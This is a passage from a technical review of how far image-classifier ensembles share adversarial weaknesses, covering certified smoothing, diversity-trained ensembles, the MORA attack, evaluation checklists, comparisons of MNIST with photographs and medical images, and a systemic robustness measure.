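| TinyImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.2 | 18% | 17% | 31% |
| TinyImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 9% | 9% | 17% |

The weighted version helps most on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with many more classes, and at large radii on MNIST. At smaller radii on MNIST it does worse than a single network, and the geometric median without varied training noise does best, with 94% at a radius of 0.5 and 85% at 1.0.

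At least one of the certified shares published for the single network on TinyImageNet must be wrong. The share rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5, but a certificate for the larger radius also covers the smaller one, so the share cannot increase with the radius.

These results can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ certificates. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.8, well beyond the radii in the table. But it doesn't allow one pixel to change from black to white, which an ℓ2 budget of 1 does.

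CEAR's guarantee also covers a different system, the combined model's majority answer over noisy copies of an image, rather than the five networks on their own. If the smoothed model is right at an altered image, the weighted average is right on more than half of that image's noisy copies. On those copies, the five networks can't all give the same wrong answer, by the same argument as for the plain average. But they could all misclassify the altered image itself, without noise. The certified shares therefore give no upper bound on the joint vulnerability of the original networks.

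## Ensembles trained to fail differently, and the stronger attacks that followed

Ordinary training does little to make an ensemble's members fail on different inputs. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another, and separately trained copies tend to lack certificates on the same images. From 2019 onwards, researchers tried to change this by training the members together and penalising shared weaknesses. The resulting ensembles looked robust in early tests, but stronger attacks later defeated many of them.

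### What independent failures would achieve

If models failed independently on attacked inputs, a large enough ensemble would almost never be wrong. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove this for majority votes. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one. In their theorem, an attack alters each input once, and an odd number $k$ of models from the set vote on the altered input. Each model errs on at most a share $p$ of these inputs, with $p$ below one half. If the errors are independent, then

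$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

The quantity in brackets is less than 1, so the bound falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. If each model errs on 20% of attacked inputs, the vote's exact error rate is 5.8% with five models and about 0.1% with 21.

A second theorem allows correlated failures. If the correlation between any two models' failures is at most ρ, then

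$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{v}{v + \left(\tfrac12 - p\right)^2}, \qquad \text{where } v = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Here $v$ is an upper limit on the variance of the share of models that err. As $k$ grows, $v$ approaches $p(1-p)\rho$, so for any $\rho$ above zero the bound levels off instead of falling exponentially. The table gives both bounds for $p = 0.2$.

| Models voting | Independent failures | Correlation up to 0.1 | Correlation up to 0.3 |
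|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| 21 | 0.9% | 20% | 37% |
| 101 | below 0.0000001% | 16% | 35% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% | 35% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the theorem gives a huge ensemble a weaker bound than the 20% already assumed for each member. The correlation would have to be below about 0.14 for the guarantee to beat a single model. Doran and Reif's first pair of digit classifiers had a correlation of 0.30 without any attack.

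The levelling off can occur in the vote's actual error rate, not just in the proof. Suppose all the models succeed or fail together on a tenth of inputs and fail independently on the rest, with each model failing on 20% of the inputs in both groups. Any two models' failures then have a correlation of 0.1, and the vote is wrong on at least 2% of inputs however many models take part.

Both theorems take $p$ and the dependence between failures as given, but an attacker can change both. The theorems apply to any method of altering inputs whose resulting failures meet their conditions. A white-box joint attack searches for inputs on which the models fail together, so conditions that held for an attack on one model may not hold for a joint attack.

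In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues made adversarial examples against only the best decision tree for each of six tabular datasets, such as credit records, then tested the other trees in the Rashomon set on them. Trees that disagreed more with the best one on ordinary data tended to do better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking many diverse trees at once takes a lot of computation and is sometimes impossible, and they report a further experiment in which switching trees still helped against attacks that targeted several trees. But they don't claim that any one measure of diversity guarantees robustness against every attack designed to beat the defence.

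### Four ways to train for diversity

Pang, Xu and colleagues proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). Making accurate networks err on different training images would lower their accuracy, so ADP diversifies only the probabilities they assign to wrong classes. For each training image, it puts each member's wrong-class probabilities into a vector, scales the vectors to length 1, and computes the squared volume they span. For two members, this is $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is largest when the vectors are orthogonal.

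Probabilities cannot be negative, so two such vectors are orthogonal only if no wrong class receives probability from both members. Given a handwritten 9, one member might divide its remaining probability between 4 and 7, and the other between 3 and 8. Altering the image to push the first member towards 4 should then do less to push the second towards 4.

ADP also rewards uncertainty in the ensemble's averaged output. Pang and colleagues prove that without this reward, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves no wrong-class probabilities to diversify. ADP most directly discourages identical mistakes, but members can still give different wrong answers to the same input, which counts towards joint vulnerability.

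GAL, which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2019, penalises ensemble members whose loss gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that raises one member's loss should have little effect on the others' losses. DVERGE, from 2020, trains each member on adversarial examples made against the other members, which takes roughly five times as much computation as ADP.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *TRS* that separating the gradients isn't enough. A gradient describes the loss only at one point, and two decision boundaries can lie very close together even if the gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. Their method, transferability reduced smooth training (TRS), therefore also penalises large gradients. It searches the neighbourhood of each training image for the point where the gradients are largest and applies the penalty there.

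A short calculation shows how the two penalties work together. Let two members have loss gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at an image, each of length at most $B$, with cosine $S$. Let β limit how fast the gradients change with distance. If a perturbation of ℓ2 size at most ε raises the two losses by $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$\min(r_1, r_2) \;\le\; \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\|g_1 + g_2\|}{2} + \frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon B\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}} + \frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

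The same square root appears in Yang and colleagues' upper bound on transfer. The root is 1 for identical gradients and about 0.71 for orthogonal ones. If the models are not smooth, β is large and the last term makes the bound useless, whatever the angle between the gradients.

Even for perfectly smooth models, orthogonal gradients only increase the perturbation a joint attack needs. Raising both losses as much as before takes a perturbation about 1.4 times as large. For $k$ members with equally long, orthogonal gradients, the factor is √k, or about 2.8 for eight members. This helps, but much less than independent failures would.

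### Results on digits and photographs

Yang and colleagues tested all four methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the ensemble classified correctly under attack. The fifth column gives results for TRS without the smoothness penalty. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Dataset, attack and ℓ∞ budget | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS without smoothing | TRS |
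|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.1 | 71.7 | 35.7 | 95.8 | 66.2 | 95.6 |
| MNIST, PGD, 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| MNIST, PGD, 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 85.1 |
| MNIST, Auto-PGD, 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.02 | 58.8 | 19.2 | 63.8 | 56.1 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.01 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 15.1 |

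Replacing one large attack step with 50 small ones cut ADP's accuracy on MNIST from 71.7% to 4.5% at the same budget. The choice of attack can also change which ensemble ranks higher. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02, ADP beats TRS under FGSM but loses to it under PGD. The version of TRS without smoothing fails completely under PGD, as the theory suggests it might.

TRS did far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though the attack budget on MNIST was much larger. But a diverse ensemble may not be the best way to protect digit classifiers. TRS kept 91.7% accuracy on MNIST under Auto-PGD at a budget of 0.1, while the best single networks in the previous section were certified robust on more than 98% of images at that budget.

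TRS looks even better against transfer attacks, which are a weaker test. When Yang and colleagues transferred adversarial examples from ordinary ensembles, TRS kept more than 85% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. The direct PGD attack had reduced its accuracy to about 85% at a budget of 0.15.

### Why summing the losses can mislead an attack

A standard attack treats an ensemble as one large network and follows the gradient of its loss. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, explain why this works badly on members trained to differ. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the first member's loss by 3 and lowers the second's by 3. These effects cancel, so the combined gradient doesn't show which way to change the pixel. But brightening it would push the first member towards an error, and darkening it would do the same to the second. Either error might change the ensemble's answer.

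Averaging the members' probabilities also causes a form of gradient masking, in which gradients fail to point an attack towards adversarial examples that exist. When a member gives the correct class a probability of nearly 1, a small change to the image barely alters that probability, so the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change would cause an error.

Yu and colleagues' model-reweighing attack (MORA) uses the members' raw scores as well as the ensemble's output. At every step, it gives more weight to members whose scores would do most to change the ensemble's answer, and none to members that are already wrong. This weighting makes opposing gradients cancel less easily and directs the search towards members that still support the correct answer.

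Yu and colleagues tested MORA on CIFAR-10 ensembles of three, five and eight small networks. The ensembles in the table average their members' probabilities, as they did in the original studies. All figures are robust accuracies in percent. The second column gives the published figures, except for TRS, which Yu and colleagues had to retrain. AutoAttack is a widely used set of four attacks.

| Ensemble | Original test, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.01 | MORA, 0.01 | MORA, 0.02 |
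|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 29.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ADP, 8 members | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 3 members | 19.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.3 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 47.4 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 25.3 | 0.8 |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 16.9 |
| TRS, 3 members (retrained) | 19.7 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
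| TRS, 8 members (retrained) | 23.6 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 1.0 |

The researchers tested 36 ensembles at a budget of 0.02, counting those that combined their members in two other ways. MORA reduced 27 of them to 2% accuracy or less, including 12 to zero. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy fell below 5% for every ensemble.

DVERGE with eight members held up best. Its accuracy at 0.01 fell by only four percentage points from the original figure, and at 0.02 it kept between 11% and 23%, depending on how the members' outputs were combined. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its use of adversarial examples in training, which resembles ordinary adversarial training.

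The evidence against TRS is weaker. No trained TRS models were available, so Yu and colleagues trained their own with the published code. These copies were only about 70% accurate on unaltered images. Under PGD at 0.01, their accuracy was 14% to 18%, while Yang and colleagues had reported 50.5% for the originals. MORA may therefore have broken weaker models than the originals. Yu and colleagues didn't test any MNIST ensembles, so their results don't directly refute the high TRS figures on digits.

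Adding more members did not always help. When Yu and colleagues tested versions of DVERGE that also used adversarial training, at a budget of 0.03, robust accuracy fell from 42.7% with three members to 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. Each ensemble was trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a member, but if members failed independently, accuracy would have risen rapidly with ensemble size.

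### When the ensemble fails but most members don't

MORA often changed an ensemble's answer without fooling most of its members. Three wrong members out of eight could be enough to change the answer when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged raw scores. A robust accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't mean joint vulnerability is 100%. A few very confident mistakes can outweigh several correct answers, as in the two-network example at the start of the report.

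Majority voting gives more information about how many members fail together, because a vote among three members can go wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. At a budget of 0.02, MORA reduced the accuracy of three-member voting ensembles to 0.0% for ADP and GAL, 0.1% for TRS and 0.9% for DVERGE. So for more than 99% of the CIFAR-10 test images, one input within the budget fooled at least two of the three members. These figures include images that the vote got wrong without an attack, which were about 31% of the test images for the retrained TRS ensemble. They don't show how often one input fooled all three members.

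The combination rule also affects how easy it is to measure robustness. For the three-member DVERGE ensemble at 0.01, measured robustness was 22 percentage points higher under the original test than under MORA when the ensemble averaged probabilities, but only 1.5 points higher when it averaged raw scores. The ensemble was also more robust under MORA when it averaged raw scores, at 36.8% compared with 25.3% when it averaged probabilities.

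### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2017, when they tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences could make a strong one. Two of the combinations they tested had parts designed to work together, and one of these was an ensemble of specialist networks. The third combined three separately developed detectors of adversarial images. Attacks designed for each whole combination succeeded with small perturbations. Although the parts had different designs, an attacker who knew all of them could search for an image that got past every one.

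A more recent case also shows how an attack can go wrong. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble from a single network. The network receives copies of the image at several resolutions. The ensemble makes predictions from the network's intermediate layers and combines them using a rule that limits the influence of any one prediction. The researchers reasoned that attacks on the final layer often leave predictions from earlier layers intact.

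Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked this defence with methods adapted to its randomness and to how it combines predictions. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), they reduced its robust accuracy from a claimed 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from a claimed 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. These figures correct the paper's first version, which reported accuracies near zero because of a programming error.

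*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an error in Zhang and colleagues' attack. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's altered image. The program limited the change within each round to 8/255 but didn't check the total distance from the original image. The perturbation reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake.

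Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a correctly limited attack. Zhang and colleagues' 14% isn't directly comparable, because they attacked a demonstration model and Fort used a larger version of the defence. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what an image looks like. At a lecture, an audience choosing from a few classes agreed with the model that an altered image of a house was a road and an altered image of the sea was a mountain. Two images are little evidence, but it is fair to ask whether such cases should count as failures.

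Randomness can hide even larger weaknesses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) examined classifiers with an extra trainable network in front that masks gradients. It combined them into ensembles that answer with a randomly chosen member. On CIFAR-10, one ensemble kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18% under an attack adapted to it. Ordinary PGD worked well on randomized ensembles whose members had only standard training, because it found inputs that fooled all of them. It failed against ensembles with more diverse members unless it averaged gradients over the random choices.

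Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection systems, cites one study in which voting ensembles did not necessarily beat single models and another in which they did. It concludes that the outcome depends on the models, their diversity, the attack and the evaluation method.

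### Checks on a low estimate

A low estimate of joint vulnerability is only credible if researchers have tried hard to rule out a weak search. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a standard checklist from 2019, which calls for attacks adapted to the defence, several different attacks, and evidence that the attacks have converged. The cases above suggest more specific checks for ensembles:

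1. The attack should match the definition of failure. A search for an input that changes the ensemble's average can stop before it fools every member, so measuring joint vulnerability needs a search that continues until they all err.
2. The attack should use each member's raw scores, try different weights for the members, and average over any random choices the system makes. Otherwise, cancelled or masked gradients can look like robustness.
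3. Several attacks should run on the same images, including one that doesn't use gradients, such as the Square attack in AutoAttack. An image counts as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. MORA was usually the strongest attack in Yu and colleagues' tests, but on the three-member GAL ensemble that averaged raw scores, AutoAttack did slightly better.
4. More steps and more random starts should no longer find many new adversarial examples. This check is necessary but not enough, since a badly directed search can also level off. On one eight-member GAL ensemble, MORA needed only 31 steps to overtake attacks that had run for 500.
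5. The success rate should rise with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this test to networks that classify images from paper ballots. One network kept 16% accuracy even when the attack could change every pixel to any value, which showed that the attack was failing.
6. A direct attack should find at least as many adversarial examples as transfer from another model does. If transferred examples work better, the direct search has missed some.
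7. A separate program should measure the distance between every final image and its original. This would have caught the error that Fort found, which made a defence look too weak instead of too strong.
8. For small networks, researchers should compare the result with an exact verifier. Amir and colleagues' gradient attacks missed about two thirds of the shared fooling inputs that their verifier found, even though nobody had trained those networks to resist attack.

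## The same measurement on digits, medical images and photographs

Most of the experiments described so far used MNIST, and researchers have repeated only some of them on other images. They have generally found that a single input can fool several models on photographs as well as on digits, and that examples made against more models transfer better. But the measured rates, perturbation sizes and ranking of methods have often changed.

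### What is unusual about MNIST

Digit images are almost black and white. In an average MNIST image, more than 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Each digit is centred inside an empty border. A good network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the digits. Photographs span the whole brightness range and show objects against varied backgrounds.

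Perturbation budgets also differ, with researchers often allowing ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST but only 8/255, or about 0.03, on colour photographs. Digits are easier to protect despite the larger budgets. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) points out that adversarially trained networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

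Suppose a program sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 before an MNIST image reaches the network. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can push a pixel across that threshold only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8, which is true of about 47 of the 784 pixels. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) adds that attacks on MNIST change the empty background as well as the digit, and the threshold resets most of that background to 0.

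In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, an ordinary network with thresholded inputs misclassified at most 11.4% of images under a many-step white-box attack at 0.3. It was about as robust as the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks. Its true vulnerability may be higher, because a threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which can make attacks that follow gradients fail.

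Thresholding works badly on photographs, where many pixels lie near the threshold. If brightness values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 would let an attacker flip about 6% of the pixels, the same share that a budget of 0.3 allows on MNIST. Thresholding also discards shading that a classifier of photographs needs. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports no similarly simple remedy for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

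Even on digits, the protection is narrow. When the researchers rotated each digit by 20° before attacking it, both the thresholding network and the one from Mądry and colleagues fell to 65% accuracy. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both below 50%. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that the leading defence of the time did little better than thresholding, and was weak against ℓ2 attacks and attacks that change only a few pixels. An attacker can also deliberately push pixels across the threshold, so *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) tests digit classifiers separately against random changes and against these attacks.

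A threshold can also erase changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows digits altered by up to about 0.5 per pixel that people read as a different digit, although the thresholded image is identical to the original. Every model given the thresholded image would keep its old answer. The usual count of joint vulnerability compares each answer with the original label, so it would count these answers as correct, and every model in the pool could be wrong without adding to the measured rate.

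### The same task with different pixels

To separate the effect of the pixels from the effect of the task, Ding and colleagues pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs towards 0 and 1, then trained and tested networks on the altered photographs. They replaced each value $x$ with

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

Setting $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged. At $p = 16$, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09, though people can still recognise the objects. Raising $p$ from 2 to 16 increased the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Smoothing the edges of MNIST digits made them harder to protect.

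Part of the gain comes from keeping the budget fixed at 8/255. Two pixels that differed by 0.2 now differ by 0.82, so the same change covers much less of the difference. Distance doesn't explain all of the gain, though. Ding and colleagues rescaled the original digits and a pure black-and-white version so that the distance between digit classes matched that of smoothed digits. Measured robustness still differed, at 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the rescaled originals and 98.6% for the rescaled black-and-white version.

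Networks can be easier to defend against attack even when the task is harder. Reducing the clothes in Fashion-MNIST to their outlines lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack from 65.3% to 86.6%.

These results are for single networks, but one robust member limits a pool's joint vulnerability. Pixels like MNIST's make individual networks easier to protect, so they also lower a pool's maximum joint vulnerability.

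### Attacking up to 18 models at once

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, ran one transfer experiment on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked several source models together and tested the resulting images on a separate target model.

Their theory splits the source models' average loss into two parts. Let $f_i$ be the output of model $i$ on the attacked image, $\bar f$ the average output of the $n$ models, and $y$ the correct value. For squared error,

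$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f_i - y)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f_i - \bar f)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Vulnerability is the loss computed on the models' average prediction, and diversity is the variance of their individual predictions. In the full theory, the averages are taken over all the models that training could produce, and an adversarial example transfers best when the sum of vulnerability and diversity is largest.

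Neither term measures how many models are wrong. Suppose the correct value is 1 and a negative output is an error. If two models both output −0.2, both are wrong, with a vulnerability of 1.44 and a diversity of 0. If they instead output 1 and −1.4, only one is wrong, but the vulnerability is still 1.44, the diversity rises to 1.44, and the average loss doubles. An attack can therefore improve by this measure while joint failures become rarer.

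For each dataset, the researchers built 54 source models from six small designs, three fully connected and three convolutional. They trained each design with three image transformations and three strengths of penalty on large weights. The target was a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network. A single attack used up to 18 source models, and the researchers added the fully connected ones first.

The success rate against the target rose with the number of source models on all three datasets. Vulnerability and diversity both rose on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell, but it was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability, so it hardly affected the total. An engineer could therefore expect an attack on more source models to transfer better on photographs too, but couldn't use the MNIST results to predict how much the models would disagree on them.

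Over a 20-step attack, diversity rose and then fell on the two greyscale datasets. On CIFAR-10, it kept rising for fully connected networks, while for convolutional networks, whether it rose or fell depended on the weight penalty.

On all three datasets, the convolutional models were added last, so the number of models and their similarity to the target increased together. Some of the improvement may therefore come from similarity rather than number. Success against the target also doesn't show that the same image fooled all the source models, so these rates don't measure joint vulnerability.

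### Choosing a separate answer for each model

Two studies from 2020 went beyond shared mistakes and tested whether one perturbation could push each model to an answer the attacker had chosen for that model. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* tested this on digits, and *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets* (Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2020) tested it on ImageNet photographs.

| | *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* | Megyeri and colleagues |
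|---|---|---|
| Images | 25 handwritten zeros | 52 to 74 photographs for each set of models |
| Models attacked together | 4 | 3 or 6 |
| Differences between models | random starting weights only | size, architecture or both |
| Chosen answers | a 9 from some models and a 0 from the rest, or different wrong digits | one wrong label for all, or a separate label for each |
| Success | all 15 subsets, on every image | every attack |
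| Measure of size | sum of the absolute pixel changes | root mean square change |

The ImageNet attack treats each model's decision boundary as flat near the current image. In one version, it finds the model furthest from its assigned answer, moves the image just far enough to produce that answer, and repeats until every model gives its assigned answer. When any wrong label was acceptable as long as all the models shared it, this took about 26 steps for three models and 58 for six, compared with 7 to 9 for a single model.

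Together, the two studies show that shared failures exist on both digits and photographs, but neither measured joint vulnerability at a fixed perturbation budget. Megyeri and colleagues let the perturbation grow until the attack succeeded. The digit study ran the fast gradient method with ε = 0.075 for up to 30 steps and stated no limit on the total change. A 100% success rate therefore shows that a suitable perturbation exists for each image tested, but it provides little evidence of how often one exists within a chosen budget.

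The sizes of the changes can't be compared directly either. On ImageNet, the average change was below 1% of the brightness range, even for all six models, and people couldn't see it. But each image has 150,528 values, so a root mean square change of 1% has an ℓ2 size of about 3.9. The same ℓ2 size spread over the 784 pixels of a digit would be a change of 14% per pixel, which is easy to see.

On digits, the average perturbation shrank as the attack fooled more of the four models. The researchers found this puzzling and suggested that their search had missed smaller perturbations. A simpler explanation may be that every attack constrained all four models, since those it didn't fool had to keep outputting 0. Fooling only one model is in principle no easier than fooling all four, and it may be harder if the decision boundaries lie close together. If this explanation is right, the result suggests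 that the networks share many weaknesses, although an attacker can still fool some without fooling the others.

Only the ImageNet study compared architectures. One set contained three DenseNets of different sizes, and another contained three networks with different designs, all made for mobile phones. Fooling the second set took somewhat larger perturbations, which Megyeri and colleagues had not expected. Its networks were smaller than the DenseNets, and smaller networks were easier to fool one at a time, so the difference in design may have made the second set harder to fool by more than the raw comparison suggests. However, the two sets were tested on different images, because each set's test included only images that all its networks classified correctly.

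### Medical images in MNIST's format

PathMNIST has MNIST's small format but contains colour microscope images of tissue in nine classes. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers that process an image as a sequence of patches, using both datasets and nine loss functions. They then attacked the models with one-step FGSM at budgets of up to 8/255.

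On MNIST, accuracy with the researchers' own loss function fell from 97.94% to 80.63% at the largest attack budget, and one other loss function did better. On PathMNIST, the same loss function reached 84.11% without an attack, but the researchers describe "catastrophic degradation" under attack for every loss function. None of the networks had adversarial training.

Medical content alone doesn't explain the contrast, because networks for DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, kept most of their accuracy. But that result is hard to interpret. About 67% of the DermaMNIST test images belong to one class, and a network that always predicts that class would withstand any attack. The researchers also enlarged the PathMNIST images to 64 × 64 pixels in three colours. Each enlarged image has 12,288 values, almost 16 times as many as a digit, and in a nearly linear network the effects of many small changes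 add up. Both the pixels and the image size could have contributed to the collapse.

The experiment attacked each network separately, so it doesn't give a joint failure rate, even though the PathMNIST networks did badly individually. The MNIST result doesn't set an upper limit on failures either, because an attack stronger than FGSM would probably lower accuracy further. The contrast between the two datasets does show that a single network's error rate on digits can be a badly wrong estimate for other small images.

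Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested adversarial examples across models on PathMNIST and three other medical datasets. On average, between 72% and 82% of examples fooled a second convolutional network, and between 91% and 93% fooled a second transformer. These figures are weak evidence about shared adversarial failures, because the success rate counts every image that a network misclassifies after the attack. The networks were trained on ImageNet photographs, with no further training on the medical images, so they would get most images wrong even without an attack. This would explain why the rate for convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% when the maximum perturbation was raised 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255.

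*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) provides better evidence from eye images, radiology and pathology. Attacks transferred considerably less well when the source and target models had learned from different data, and different architectures reduced transfer further. Most MNIST experiments use the same 60,000 images to train every model, so their results may overestimate transfer between hospital systems whose makers collected data separately. However, Szegedy and colleagues found substantial transfer between digit classifiers trained on separate halves of the data.

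### Defences that worked only on digits

Some systems add a detector to reject images that look adversarial. An attacker then needs one image that fools both the classifier and the detector, much as in a joint attack on two models. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such defences, several of them on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows how well four kinds of defence worked against an attacker who targeted only the classifier.

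| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra network or class trained to recognise attacks | caught 98% or more | caught 70%, but with false alarms on 40% of ordinary images |
| Principal components of the pixels | attacks stood out | no detectable difference |
| Similarity to training images inside the network | attacks stood out | 80% of adversarial images looked more typical than the originals |
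| Disagreement when random units are switched off | caught 75% | caught 95% |

The second detector relied on MNIST's empty border. Principal components are directions in which the images vary, ordered from most to least variation, and on MNIST the last ones lie almost entirely in border pixels that are nearly always 0. Ordinary attacks brightened those pixels slightly, and the detector picked up the change. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border.

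The last row is an exception, since random switching worked better on photographs. It also held up best when Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together. Their attack succeeded 98% of the time after they summed the losses of several randomly altered copies of the network, in effect attacking all the copies at once. The average ℓ2 perturbation grew from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The defence looks stronger on CIFAR-10 when judged by the relative increase, although people still couldn't see the changes there, while those on MNIST were becoming visible.

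Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody should judge a defence on MNIST alone. The same advice applies to ensembles trained for diversity, because their ranking can reverse from one dataset to another. Under FGSM, TRS kept far more accuracy than ADP on MNIST but less on CIFAR-10. The weighted version of CEAR did worse than a single network at small radii on MNIST, but better on small photographs.

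## How many inputs it takes to fool a pool of twenty digit classifiers

An attacker who faces many separately run systems can send different inputs to different systems instead of finding one that fools them all, and fooling most of them may be enough. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a measure for this situation, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR). It is the smallest number of altered inputs that together fool a chosen share of a model pool, divided by the number of models in the pool. They tried it on MNIST classifiers, then used it to argue that language models trained on the same teacher model's outputs come to share weaknesses.

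### The definition

For an image $x$ and a pool of $M$ models, let $C(x')$ be the set of models that an altered image $x'$ fools. To fool a share $1-\delta$ of the pool, an attacker must fool at least $\tau = \lceil (1-\delta)M \rceil$ models. Then

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\left\{\, |V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge \tau \right\}$$

where $V$ is any set of altered images within the budget. A model counts as fooled if at least one image in $V$ fools it. In a pool of 20 with a target of 85%, τ is 17. If no single altered image fools 17 models but two images together do, SAR is 2/20, or 0.10. Researchers calculate this for each test image and average the results.

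When the target is the whole pool, an image has the lowest possible SAR, $1/M$, exactly when one input fools every model. The pool's joint vulnerability is the share of such images. For the other images, SAR adds information about how many inputs an attacker would need. The table gives five made-up cases for a pool of 20 and a target of 17.

| Groups of models that one input can fool | Most models fooled at once | Inputs needed | SAR |
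|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Models 1–10 together, or models 11–20 together | 10 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Models 1–10 together, or any one of the others | 10 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Any one model | 1 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Models 1–16 together, but never models 17–20 | 16 | target out of reach | 1 |

In the first four cases an attacker can fool every model individually, so the individual attack success rate is 100%, yet SAR ranges from 0.05 to 0.85. In the second and third cases the best single input fools ten models, but the number of additional inputs needed to fool the rest differs greatly.

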